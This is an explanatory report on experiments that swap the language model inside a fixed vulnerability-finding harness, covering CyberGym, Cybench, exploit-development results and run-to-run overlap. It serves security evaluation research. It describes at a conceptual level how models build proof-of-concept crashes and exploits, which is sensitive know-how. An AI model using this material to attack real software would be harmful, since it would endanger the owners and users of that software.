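# Experiments that swap the language model inside a fixed vulnerability-finding harness

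## What is swapped and what is held fixed

An AI system that finds software vulnerabilities consists of a language model and a harness. The language model takes in text and produces text. The harness is everything around it: the prompts, the tools for reading files and running programs, and the code that calls the model, returns results to it and checks its output. A model-swap experiment runs the same harness on the same tasks with a different language model. If the harness does stay the same, any difference in results beyond chance comes from the model.

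These experiments exist because neither the model nor the harness finds vulnerabilities alone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, tests the harness and the model together. A team whose system finds twice as many bugs as it did a year ago may want to know how much of the gain came from its own code and how much from a newer model. Someone trying to judge how much a new model helps attackers also needs to separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

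### One bug, from source code to proof

A vulnerability is a fault in a program that an attacker can exploit. In an invented example, a program opens image files, some of which include a palette, a table of up to 256 colours at three bytes each. The program reserves 768 bytes of memory for the palette, then reads a colour count from the file and copies that many colours into the reserved space without checking that the count is at most 256. If a file gives a count of 300, the program copies 900 bytes, and the last 132 overwrite whatever is next in memory. An attacker who chooses those bytes well may be able to run their own code.

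*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides discovery into understanding the source code, inferring what an input must satisfy, building the input, running it and correcting it after feedback. In the image program, the system must first notice a copy whose length comes from the file. The program reaches that copy only when the file opens with the right four bytes and a later byte marks it as a palette image. Suppose the system's first file meets both conditions and has a count of 300, but contains no colours. The program prints "truncated file" and exits. The system adds 900 bytes of colour data and tries again, and the copy goes ahead.

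Even then the program might exit normally, because the 132 stray bytes may fall on unused memory. Testers therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, a set of checks that report memory errors and other faults when they occur. The sanitizer stops the program at the first byte past the palette and prints the kind of fault and the chain of function calls that led to it. The file is now a proof of concept (PoC), an input that shows a vulnerability is real by triggering it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, calls this a proof of vulnerability in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition for automated security systems.

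The crash could still come from another fault in the same program. To find out, the tester runs the file on two versions of the program, from before and after the developers fixed the palette bug. If the old version crashes and the patched one rejects the file and exits normally, the file triggers the fault that the patch removed. If both crash, the file triggers a different fault, or the patch is incomplete. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to 1,507 known vulnerabilities.

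The check needs a patch, so it suits reproduction, which means triggering a known vulnerability, usually from a description of it. In open-ended discovery, the system looks for any vulnerability in a codebase without being told what is there, and a new bug has no patched version yet. The system's output is a list of reports that somebody has to sort. The false-report rate is the share of those reports that later review rejects or cannot confirm. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, count a report against the system if review rejects it, review leaves it uncertain or the attempt to prove it gets stuck. If a system files 40 reports and review confirms 28, the rate is 12/40, or 30%. The more familiar false-positive rate can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many harmless places in the code the system rightly passed over.

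Reproduction has its own weakness because the model may have seen the vulnerability, its patch or its public advisory in training. A model that has seen the palette patch could write the right file without reading much of the code.

### The parts of a harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how one harness, OpenAI's Codex, works. Codex assembles a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool request, such as a command to open a file. If the output is a tool request, Codex carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. The prompt grows with every round, but each model has a context window, a limit on how much text one call can hold. Codex therefore replaces the conversation with a shorter version when the prompt passes a set length.

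Other harnesses follow the same pattern with different choices at each step. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into six parts, which might do the following in the search for the palette bug.

| Part | What it does | In the image program |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Turns events outside the model into text | Shortens a sanitizer report to the fault and the nearest function calls |
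| Context | Selects the text for each call | Supplies the instructions and drops old file listings |
| Control loop | Calls the model, retries and stops | Ends the search after 100 rounds |
| Action | Offers tools and carries out requests | Opens source files, writes the image file, runs the program |
| State | Keeps files and notes between steps | Saves the first, truncated file for the next attempt |
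| Verification | Checks results and enforces permissions | Runs the file again before reporting a bug |

Any of these can decide the outcome. If the observation part returned only an exit code, the model would never receive the words "truncated file" and would have much less information for its second attempt.

Many writers call the harness a scaffold. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) also records a narrower usage, in which the harness is only the loop that calls the model and the scaffold is its prompts and tool descriptions. The broad sense suits model swaps better because anything outside the model can affect the result. Anthropic also distinguishes the evaluation harness, which sets the tasks and grades the answers. The run on the patched image program is part of the evaluation harness because the system under test never gets to use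 that version.

Large systems often put one harness inside another. An outer pipeline might choose which files to examine and then hand each one to a runner, the agent loop that connects a model to the pipeline. The runner can be Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, or mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source loop that works with models from many companies.

### The model effect and the interaction

Write Y(m, h, b) for the success rate of model m in harness h at budget b. The budget is the most that the system may spend on a task, in money, time or tokens (the fragments of text that models process and providers charge for). The model effect of replacing m1 with m2 is

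Y(m2, h, b) − Y(m1, h, b).

In open-ended discovery, where there is no fixed list of targets, Y can be the number of confirmed vulnerabilities instead.

The same h and b stand in both terms, so the result belongs to one harness at one budget. Suppose two models each try to reproduce 100 vulnerabilities in two harnesses, at $2 per task, with these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B | Model effect (B − A) |
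|---|---|---|---|
| Harness 1: reads and writes files | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Harness 2: also runs the program and returns sanitizer reports | 45% | 40% | −5 points |

Model B is better at working out an input from the source code alone, and Model A gains more from seeing its errors. The interaction is the difference in the model effect between the two harnesses, here −5 − 15 = −20 points. The average model effect, +5 points, does not match the effect in either harness. An interaction does not always reverse the ranking. If Model B had scored 50% in Harness 2, it would have led in both harnesses and the interaction would have been −10 points; at 60%, the interaction would have been zero.

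The budget matters in the same way. At $10 per task, Model A might rise to 34% in Harness 1 by trying more files, while Model B, whose failures come from misreading the code, stays near 36%. The model effect would then drop from 15 points to 2, even though the models and the harness are the same.

Interactions are harder to measure than model effects. If the 100 tasks in each cell were independent samples, the model effect in Harness 1 would have a standard error of about 6 points. The interaction is calculated from all four cells, so its standard error would be about 9 points, and even a 20-point interaction would be barely statistically significant. Using the same tasks in every cell usually reduces both standard errors.

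### Three designs

The plain model swap runs many models in the same harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, call this a locked-harness protocol and treat the resulting ranking as valid only for that harness. The design needs only one set of runs per model.

Running one model in many harnesses measures what the harness contributes. This helps a team that has chosen a model and wants to know which tools to build, but it doesn't show whether the next model would benefit from the same tools.

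A crossed experiment runs every chosen model in every chosen harness, so ten models and four harnesses require 40 sets of runs. The experimenter can then compare each model's effect across harnesses and so measure the interaction between model and harness, which neither of the designs with fewer runs allows. According to Zhang and colleagues, the smallest valid version has two models and two harnesses, with the same task order, execution environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules throughout. The two harnesses must also differ in something likely to matter, such as the format in which tools return errors.

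Shi and colleagues tested seven models and five harnesses but only 15 of the 35 possible combinations, and they ran only one harness with all seven models. These gaps weaken the design because the average for a harness tested with a single model reflects that model as much as the harness.

### Where "fixed" becomes doubtful

All of this assumes that h stays the same when m changes. Suppose a pipeline picks suspicious files, sends each to an agent and has a second session re-check the findings, but uses Claude Code as the runner for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. The choice of files, the task prompt and the order of the stages stay the same, but each runner brings its own instructions, tools and limits. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by default a minimal runner called PI has four tools and no limit on turns, while another, OpenHands, stops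 after 500 steps or when it detects that the model is stuck.

In the invented table, this means comparing Model A in Harness 1 with Model B in Harness 2, a gap of 20 points. If the model is changed first, it accounts for 15 of those points and the harness for 5. If the harness is changed first, it accounts for 25 and the model for −5. Both splits are correct, and there is no way to choose between them from these two cells alone. Galea Curmi and Wilde therefore refer to "model–runner configurations", and Vats and Golev (2026) argue in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that the model–harness pair should be the unit of comparison.

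Using one runner for every model removes most of the difficulty, but not always all of it. Bolin explains that Codex comes with instructions written for particular models and loads the set for the chosen model unless the user names another file. By default, changing the model therefore also changes part of the prompt.

The same tools can also be offered to models through different protocols. With native tool calls, the harness gives the model provider a list of tools, and the model's request comes back as a structured object. With text actions, the model writes the command in its ordinary output, and the harness finds it by its markers. The image program and the sanitizer report are the same in both cases, but the chance of a malformed request differs. A model that has had little training on one of the formats may waste turns on errors unrelated to security. Tools can similarly be offered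 as shell commands or through MCP, a standard for connecting tools to models. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) treats that choice as a factor separate from both the model and the harness, and it records which tools the models called, because these can differ from the tools offered.

An identical prompt can still favour one model. Suppose a developer spends a month working with Model A and adds an instruction to the prompt each time it fails, such as "build the file with a script" or "do not stop at the first error message". Model B then gets a prompt written to correct Model A's failings, with no equivalent work done on its own. Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *MetaVul*, warn that when a harness is static, improvements made on one model may not carry over to others. Whether this spoils the experiment depends on its purpose. A team about to change the model in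 a running system should test with the old prompt, because the new model will start with that prompt. To show that Model B is the weaker model, the team would have to put the same amount of work into a prompt for Model B, so the two models would be tested with different prompts.

Giving each model the same dollar budget lets the cheaper model make more attempts. Under a cap of $2 per task, a model that costs $10 per million tokens gets 200,000 tokens, and one that costs $2 gets a million. If an attempt takes 50,000 tokens, the first model has 4 attempts and the second has 20. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success for both models, independently of the others. The more expensive model then solves 34% of the tasks and the cheaper one 88%. The real gap would usually be smaller, because a model that misreads a condition in the code tends to misread it on every attempt. An equal dollar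 budget is the right choice for a buyer who wants the most bugs for the money. An equal token budget would give both models the same number of attempts, but the more expensive model would cost five times as much to run.

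## The difference a model makes inside one harness

CyberGym is the usual reference point for model swaps in vulnerability research. Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley released it in June 2025 with results for nine models, and their revised paper for a 2026 conference has eleven. Every model ran in OpenHands on the same tasks, and the share of tasks solved ranged from 0.1% to 17.9%.

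### CyberGym's tasks and grading

The tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source programs, which means running them on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. For each bug, OSS-Fuzz keeps an input that triggers it and reruns that input as the developers update their code. Wang and colleagues used these inputs to find the change that fixed each bug, then compiled the program from before and after that change. This gave them 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 projects, nearly all written in C or C++. The median task has 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code, while the median patch changes seven lines.

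CyberGym has four levels, which differ in how much the model receives. The last column gives the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at each.

| Level | What the model receives | GPT-4.1 in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The unpatched source code | 3.5% |
| 1 | Also a short description of the vulnerability | 9.4% |
| 2 | Also the chain of function calls that led to the known crash | 13.1% |
| 3 | Also the patch and the patched source code | 17.1% |

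Level 1 is the main task, and nearly all published scores are for it. The descriptions have a median length of 24 words. GPT-4.1, which is also one of the models tested, wrote them from the developers' notes on each patch. Reviewers checked 150 of the selected tasks and judged that 96% of the descriptions had enough detail. At every level, the model can submit a file to the unpatched program, read the exit code and output, and try again.

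The information supplied can matter as much as the model. When given the patch, GPT-4.1 did almost as well as Claude Sonnet 4, the best model at level 1, did with only the description. A comparison of two models therefore has to use the same information for both, as well as the same harness and budget.

A file succeeds if it crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one, the same check as for the palette bug. In June 2025 Wang and colleagues also counted any file that crashed the patched version as a second kind of success. The revised paper drops this from the score. It also replaces the patched program in 18 tasks where the developers' first fix was incomplete. These changes barely affect the comparison of models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 11.9% and GPT-4.1 scores 9.4% in both versions.

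### Eleven models in OpenHands

Each model had at most 100 rounds per task. To save money, Wang and colleagues turned off extended reasoning wherever they could and set GPT-5's reasoning effort to minimal.

| Model | Success rate at level 1 | In the June 2025 version? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | Yes |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 7.8% | No |
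| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.6% | Yes |
| o4-mini | 2.5% | Yes |
| R2E-Gym-32B | 2.0% | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.9% | Yes |
| OpenHands-LM-32B | 1.7% | Yes |
| SWE-Gym-32B | 0.1% | Yes |

With 1,507 tasks, chance matters much less than in the small invented tables of the previous section. If the tasks were independent samples, the 6-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the 2.5-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 would be a little over twice its standard error. These standard errors account only for chance in which tasks were included, not for whether the harness suits one model better than another or whether some of the answers were in the models' training data. On training data, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between older and newer vulnerabilities for the four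 models they could check. The o4-mini score also reflects how often that model stopped to ask the user for confirmation.

The difference between models also varies with the length of the input a task needs. Wang and colleagues grouped the tasks by the length of the known PoC. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 55.3% of tasks with PoCs under 10 bytes, 14.5% of those between 100 and 1,000 bytes, and 12.3% of those above 100,000 bytes. GPT-4.1 solved 43.5%, 5.4%, and 2.7%, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4 led in every group, but it solved 1.3 times as many tasks as GPT-4.1 in the group with the shortest PoCs and more than four times as many in the group with the longest. A benchmark with mostly short PoCs would have made the two models look more alike.

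Reasoning effort changed the ranking. On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 rose from 7.7% with minimal effort to 22.0% with high effort, the highest figure in the revised paper. Claude Sonnet 4 rose only from 17.7% to 19.3% with extended thinking on. GPT-5 thus went from 10 points behind Claude Sonnet 4 to almost 3 points ahead, though that lead is smaller than its standard error of about 3.3 points. The swap was also not quite clean, because Wang and colleagues switched off native tool use for the Claude models, which did their extended thinking only after a user message and not after a tool result.

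### Why OpenHands

In the June 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues say they tested the models in OpenHands because it had done best with GPT-4.1. They had run GPT-4.1 in four harnesses, each set to cost about $2 per task. OpenHands and Codex were general coding harnesses, while EnIGMA and the harness from an earlier benchmark called Cybench were for security competitions. The revised paper gives 9.4% for OpenHands, 9.0% for the Cybench harness, 7.4% for Codex and 7.2% for EnIGMA.

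This way of choosing the harness gives GPT-4.1 an advantage, because it runs in the one that suited it best, while another model might have done better in one of the other three. The Claude models' measured lead over GPT-4.1 is therefore, if anything, too small, and the gap between GPT-4.1 and the models below it may be too large. Chance adds to the advantage, because the highest of four noisy scores is more likely to be a lucky one. OpenHands beat the Cybench harness by only about six tasks out of 1,507, so a repeat of the experiment could easily have picked the Cybench harness.

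Moving GPT-4.1 from the best harness to the worst would have lowered its score by 2.2 points, which suggests how large the distortion might be. A shift of that size could reverse the order of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 at minimal effort, whose scores are 1.6 points apart. It could not raise DeepSeek-V3's score from 3.6% to 9.4% unless that model depends on its harness much more than GPT-4.1 does. For three of the models, SWE-Gym-32B, R2E-Gym-32B and OpenHands-LM-32B, an unfamiliar harness can hardly explain scores of 2% or less, because their developers had specialised them for repairing software in OpenHands.

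The 17.8-point range across models and the 2.2-point range across harnesses depend on which models and harnesses Wang and colleagues tested, so they don't show that the model matters eight times as much. The models ran from small open-weight ones to the flagships of 2025, while all four harnesses were established systems. A crude harness without feedback from the program would have widened the range across harnesses. The experiment also covered only 14 of the 44 possible pairs of model and harness, and only GPT-4.1 ran in more than one harness, so we can't use the results to calculate any interaction between model and harness.

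GPT-4.1 also solved different tasks in different harnesses, even where its totals were similar. Together, its runs in the four harnesses solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice the best single result. Four attempts in one harness would also produce part of that gain, because a model that fails a task once may solve it on the next try.

### A search without descriptions

Wang and colleagues also compared models in open-ended discovery by running OpenHands at level 0 on the latest versions of 431 OSS-Fuzz projects, with 1,748 programs to attack. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes, from which they confirmed 7 zero-days (previously unreported vulnerabilities) after removing duplicates and studying the causes by hand. GPT-5 at high effort produced 56 crashes and 22 confirmed zero-days.

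Both models found four of the same zero-days. GPT-5 also found 18 that GPT-4.1 missed, and GPT-4.1 found 3 that GPT-5 missed. If each of those 21 had been equally likely to be found by either model, a split this uneven would occur about once in 700 experiments. GPT-5 found more because it triggered more crashes. The share of crashes that led to a distinct new vulnerability was similar, at 44% for GPT-4.1 and 39% for GPT-5.

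The comparison has several weaknesses. GPT-4.1's 16 crashes already appear in the June 2025 paper, two months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the two models probably searched different versions of some projects. Each model had only one run, although Wang and colleagues noted in that paper that fuzzing researchers recommend 30 runs of 24 hours each for a fair comparison, which would be very expensive with language models. The result also applies only to GPT-5 at high effort. At minimal effort, GPT-5 had done slightly worse than GPT-4.1 at reproduction, and nobody ran that setting on the 431 projects.

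Wang and colleagues note that GPT-5 also beat GPT-4.1 at reproducing known vulnerabilities, and take this as a sign that CyberGym scores reliably predict discovery. The finding is encouraging, but with only two models, the two rankings had an even chance of agreeing by luck. Establishing a correlation would require testing many more models in the open-ended run.

### Cybench, an earlier and smaller experiment

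*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which appeared ten months before CyberGym, combined a model swap with a small crossed experiment. Its 40 tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. Solving a task requires finding and exploiting a weakness, but in a small system built as a puzzle.

Eight models ran in a harness called structured bash. In each round, the model wrote a reflection on the last result, a plan, its reasoning and a log, followed by one shell command. Each model had one attempt at each task, with a limit of 15 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks, GPT-4o 12.5%, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-preview 10% each, and the other four between 5% and 7.5%. One task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so the best and worst models were only five tasks apart. Zhang, Perry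 and colleagues changed the harness slightly for o1-preview, raising the output limit from 2,000 to 32,768 tokens because the model often returned nothing at the lower limit.

The two strongest models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, then ran in four versions of the harness. The action-only version kept only the command. The pseudoterminal version gave the model a live terminal session, which can run interactive programs, and the last version added web search. Each model had three attempts per task, and the best one counted.

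| Harness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Model effect (Claude − GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured bash | 17.5% | 17.5% | 0 points |
| Action-only | 15.0% | 12.5% | +2.5 points |
| Pseudoterminal | 20.0% | 10.0% | +10 points |
| Web search | 20.0% | 15.0% | +5 points |

In structured bash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led by 5 points with one attempt but had no lead with three. In the pseudoterminal, it led by 10 points. The interaction between these two harnesses is therefore 10 points, because one model gained from the live terminal and the other lost. Zhang, Perry and colleagues suggest that a more flexible tool is also more complex, so it can help a model that uses it well and hold back one that does not.

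However, ten points is four of the 40 tasks. If the tasks in each cell were independent samples, the interaction would have a standard error of about 12 points. The interaction was in the same direction on a second measure, in which the models had to answer intermediate questions about each task before the final one. The pseudoterminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success on the final question from 17.5% to 27.5% and lowered GPT-4o's from 22.5% to 20%. This adds only a little evidence because the models and tasks were the same. Cybench gave an early reason to suspect that harness changes affect models differently, but it had too few tasks to establish this.

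### Rising scores after 2025

By 2026 AI companies were publishing their own CyberGym scores. In April, Anthropic reported 83% for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, which describes its pre-release testing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65%. An online transcription of the card's charts, *Section 3*, lists the older Claude Opus 4.5 at 51%. LLM Stats, a site that collects published results, lists 81.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. In June, OpenAI reported 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security researchers, according to Sina's *OpenAI“抓虫AI”登顶测试榜 能发现漏洞更能一键打补丁* (2026).

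The models have clearly improved a great deal, but the rise on CyberGym from 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 does not measure the effect of the model alone. The first figure comes from OpenHands with a limit of 100 rounds and about 2,000 tokens of output per call. For the second, Anthropic gave each model one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks, with extended thinking off but with a tool for writing down its reasoning between steps. Anthropic's account does not name the harness or give a limit on rounds, tokens or cost. The 49-point rise could reflect a better harness and a larger budget as well as a better model. Finding the model's share would require running Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's setup or Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands with the old limits.

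The 16-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is easier to interpret because Anthropic reported both scores, with the same sampling settings, and the standard error is only about 1.6 points. It is unclear whether Anthropic ran the older model again or reused an earlier score. For Cybench, on the same pages, it gave Mythos Preview 10 trials per task and the other models 30. It also warned that its figures might differ from those it had published before, because it had found correct answers marked as wrong. A model's score can therefore change from one release to the next even if the model stays the same.

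Comparisons between companies are weaker still. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) compiled the results in Anthropic's card and noted that the Mythos figures came from Anthropic's own harness, while competitors' figures came from their own publications. The official CyberGym leaderboard, which Wang and colleagues maintain, lists the agent, the model and the number of trials in separate columns, and neighbouring rows can differ in all three.

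Scores on CyberGym level 1 are also close to the maximum. Several companies now claim more than 90%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* by the security company depthfirst. Depthfirst attributes some of the remaining failures to faults in the tasks, such as a description that does not match the patch, and warns that the difference between 90% and 95% may come from tuning to the benchmark. When scores are this high, two models of quite different ability can score almost the same. Mythos Preview has already reached the maximum on Cybench, where it solved all 35 of the tasks that Anthropic ran, in every trial.

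Newer tests leave models more room to improve. BB Arena, a benchmark of 100 private web applications and programming interfaces, had results for 31 model configurations in November 2026. It gives models no source code, so it tests different skills from CyberGym. In BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 leads with 22 tasks solved, followed by Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 21 each. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 12 and Claude Haiku 5.5 solved none. With 100 tasks, the order of the top three is not meaningful, but the gap between the top and bottom scores is far too large to be due to chance. The configurations also differ in reasoning effort, with Claude Opus 5 set to "High" and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to "Max".

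Different model names may no longer indicate different underlying models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, and according to its *System Card* (2026), they are one model with different safeguards, so swapping one for the other in a harness would measure the effect of the safeguards.

### Mythos Preview and the step from crash to exploit

CyberGym tests only whether a model can trigger a crash. An attacker usually wants an exploit, which uses the fault to take control of the program. Anthropic found a far larger difference between its models in writing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with vulnerabilities that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos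 Preview did so 181 times and took partial control in another 29 attempts.

According to the system card, Anthropic gave the model crashes in 50 categories and asked it to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which requires running code of the attacker's choice. Anthropic ran five trials per category, 250 in total. The model attacked the JavaScript engine alone, without the sandbox and other defences that surround it in the real browser.

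The 250 trials were much less varied than their number implies, because almost every success relied on the same two bugs, whichever category the model had started from. Anthropic repeated the test without those bugs. Mythos Preview still came first, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better than before. After reading some of the transcripts, Anthropic suggested that in the first test Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two bugs as the most promising and spent its effort on them, but couldn't finish the exploit. Across both tests, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. These counts are a better measure of the two models' range than the earlier figures of 181 and 2, which mostly measure how reliably each model could exploit a few particular bugs.

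In another Anthropic test, with many more targets, Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects. They graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control over what the program does next. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases, level 2 in about 100 and level 3 once. Mythos Preview had 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, more than twice as many as either older model. It also had a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5, which neither older model reached.

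It is unclear how many of the thousands of new vulnerabilities that Anthropic announced at the same time were found because of the new model and how many because of the scale of the search. Carlini and colleagues do not report giving Opus 4.6 the same files and budget, and the search of the OpenBSD operating system alone took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The harness was simple, and the team had used it with earlier models. It started Claude Code in an isolated container with the source code and a request to find a vulnerability, and pointed each copy at a different file. Claude also ranked the files beforehand by how likely they were to contain bugs, and a final Mythos Preview agent judged whether each report was real and important. Changing the model in this harness would therefore change the ranking of files and the checking of reports as well as the search.

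Two outside benchmarks soon allowed a check of the result on exploits, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, has 41 patched vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. The models run in an identical harness with up to 300 turns, in two variants with three trials each. In the second variant, the harness also prompts the model to continue if it stops early and to finish if it is near the limit. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities, and no other model in that harness did so on any. The only other model on the leaderboard to succeed ran in a proprietary harness and did so on 2. All the models could trigger the bugs, so a test that stopped there, as CyberGym does,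 would have shown little difference between them.

ExploitGym, a successor to CyberGym with 898 vulnerabilities, keeps the prompts and the two-hour limit the same but runs each model in the harness that its developer recommends. Mythos Preview exploited the intended vulnerability in 157 tasks (17.5%) and Opus 4.6 in 15. Both ran in Claude Code, so this is a model swap. A comparison with an OpenAI model on the same benchmark would change the harness as well. OpenAI reported a score of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber is probably much better at this than Mythos Preview, but the 31-point gap doesn't measure how much better because the harness also differs.

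### AISLE's reply

Shortly after Anthropic's announcement, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, argued that the system around the model matters more than the model. His main evidence, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, is a test of small, cheap models on the bugs Anthropic had highlighted. One was a buffer overflow in the FreeBSD operating system's file-sharing code, the same kind of error as the palette bug. All eight models found it. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens.

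Fort gave the models the vulnerable function instead of asking them to search FreeBSD for it. He told them that the function handles data from the network and that the length in question comes from the incoming packet, then asked for an assessment in a single call without tools. The task, the harness and the model all differ from Anthropic's. GPT-4.1's score on CyberGym rose from 3.5% to 9.4% when it received a description averaging about two dozen words, which suggests how much the task can matter, since that description did not isolate the function as Fort did. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* also objects that the small models knew where to look and had hints about what to look for.

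Fort tested only one step in discovery, recognising the fault, and he acknowledges that his experiments do not cover searching a whole codebase. His FreeBSD result shows that recognising the overflow does not take an expensive model once the model has been given the function. A subtler bug in OpenBSD, which depends on numbers so far apart that comparing them gives the wrong answer, was harder for the models. Only one of eight recovered the full chain of reasoning, and another described the code as robust.

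A follow-up test two days later weakened the FreeBSD result too. A reader had found that one of the models still reported the vulnerability after it was fixed. Fort then ran six models three times each on the original and the patched function. They flagged the original in all 18 runs and the patched version in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. The first test could not distinguish a model that recognized the bug from one that calls all code vulnerable.

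In a real search of a codebase with 10,000 functions, one of them vulnerable, a model that wrongly flags two-thirds of the safe functions would file more than 6,600 false reports along with the real one. The false-positive rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, because a patched function still resembles the vulnerable one and Fort's prompt encouraged the models to look for problems. Even a 5% rate would produce 500 false reports. Fort takes the result as support for his view, since the rest of the system has to remove those errors, but it is equally consistent with a better model making fewer of them.

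Fort's own results on exploits fit Anthropic's. He told the models which defences were missing and asked how they would fit an attack of more than 1,000 bytes into about 300. None proposed Mythos Preview's solution, which was to split the attack across several requests. Several proposed plausible alternatives, but nobody ran them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which draws on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, also identifies exploit development, as distinct from finding vulnerabilities, as the area of a major advance.

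A test that held the task constant would run the small models on the whole of FreeBSD in Anthropic's harness, at the same cost, and count the confirmed bugs and false reports. Running Mythos Preview on Fort's extracted functions, both unpatched and patched, would also help. AISLE's record of more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects is evidence that its system works, but AISLE and Anthropic used different harnesses, targets and budgets. Fort comes closest to a model swap when he remarks that Anthropic's models did not consistently outperform the alternatives in AISLE's own pipeline, but he gives no figures.

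## Which vulnerabilities each model finds, and how much repeat runs differ

Two models that each solve 20% of a benchmark may solve the same tasks or entirely different ones. A team that can afford to run both needs to know which. This is hard to determine because even the same model, run twice on the same code in the same harness, returns different lists of vulnerabilities. A language model picks its words partly at random, so two runs soon diverge and open different files.

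### Overlap, union and the Jaccard index

In this invented example, two models search a program twice each, and every run finds six bugs.

| Run | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Model A, first run | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Model A, second run | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| Model B, first run | 1, 2, 3, 9, 10, 11 |
| Model B, second run | 1, 2, 9, 10, 12, 13 |

The overlap of the two first runs is the set of bugs that both found, here 1, 2 and 3. Their union is the set that at least one of them found, which has nine bugs. The Jaccard index is the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union:

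J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 3/9 = 0.33.

Identical lists have an index of 1, and lists with nothing in common have an index of 0.

The index of 0.33 between the models partly reflects differences between runs of the same model. Model A's two runs share only four of eight bugs, an index of 0.5, and so do Model B's. Across the four possible pairings of a Model A run with a Model B run, the average index is 0.27. Repeating a run with the same model therefore lowers the index from 1 to 0.5, and changing the model lowers it further to 0.27. Two runs of the same model find eight distinct bugs in total, while one run of each model finds 9.5 on average.

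Two runs of the same model can overlap very little by chance alone. If each run independently has probability p of finding each bug, their Jaccard index will be about p/(2 − p), which is 0.33 when p is 50% and 0.11 when p is 20%. Real runs usually overlap more than this because some bugs are easy and turn up nearly every time.

The index also falls when one list is longer than the other. In CyberGym's open-ended search, GPT-4.1 found 7 zero-days and GPT-5 found 22, with 4 in common, so their index is 4/25, or 0.16. If GPT-5 had found all 7 of GPT-4.1's zero-days, the index would still have been only 7/22, or 0.32. Each model was run once, so the results also don't show how much two GPT-5 runs would have overlapped.

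### The DeepSec pipeline and its target

Galea Curmi and Wilde ran each of 24 model–runner configurations twice on the same code. Their harness was DeepSec, an open-source vulnerability scanner from Vercel Labs that works in three stages:

1. In the scan stage, ordinary pattern matching picks out files that are likelier than most to contain a vulnerability. No language model takes part, so every configuration starts from the same files.
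2. In the process stage, an agent investigates the files in batches and writes up its findings, each with a severity label.
3. In the revalidation stage, the same model re-checks each finding in a new session. Only the findings that it still considers real go forward.

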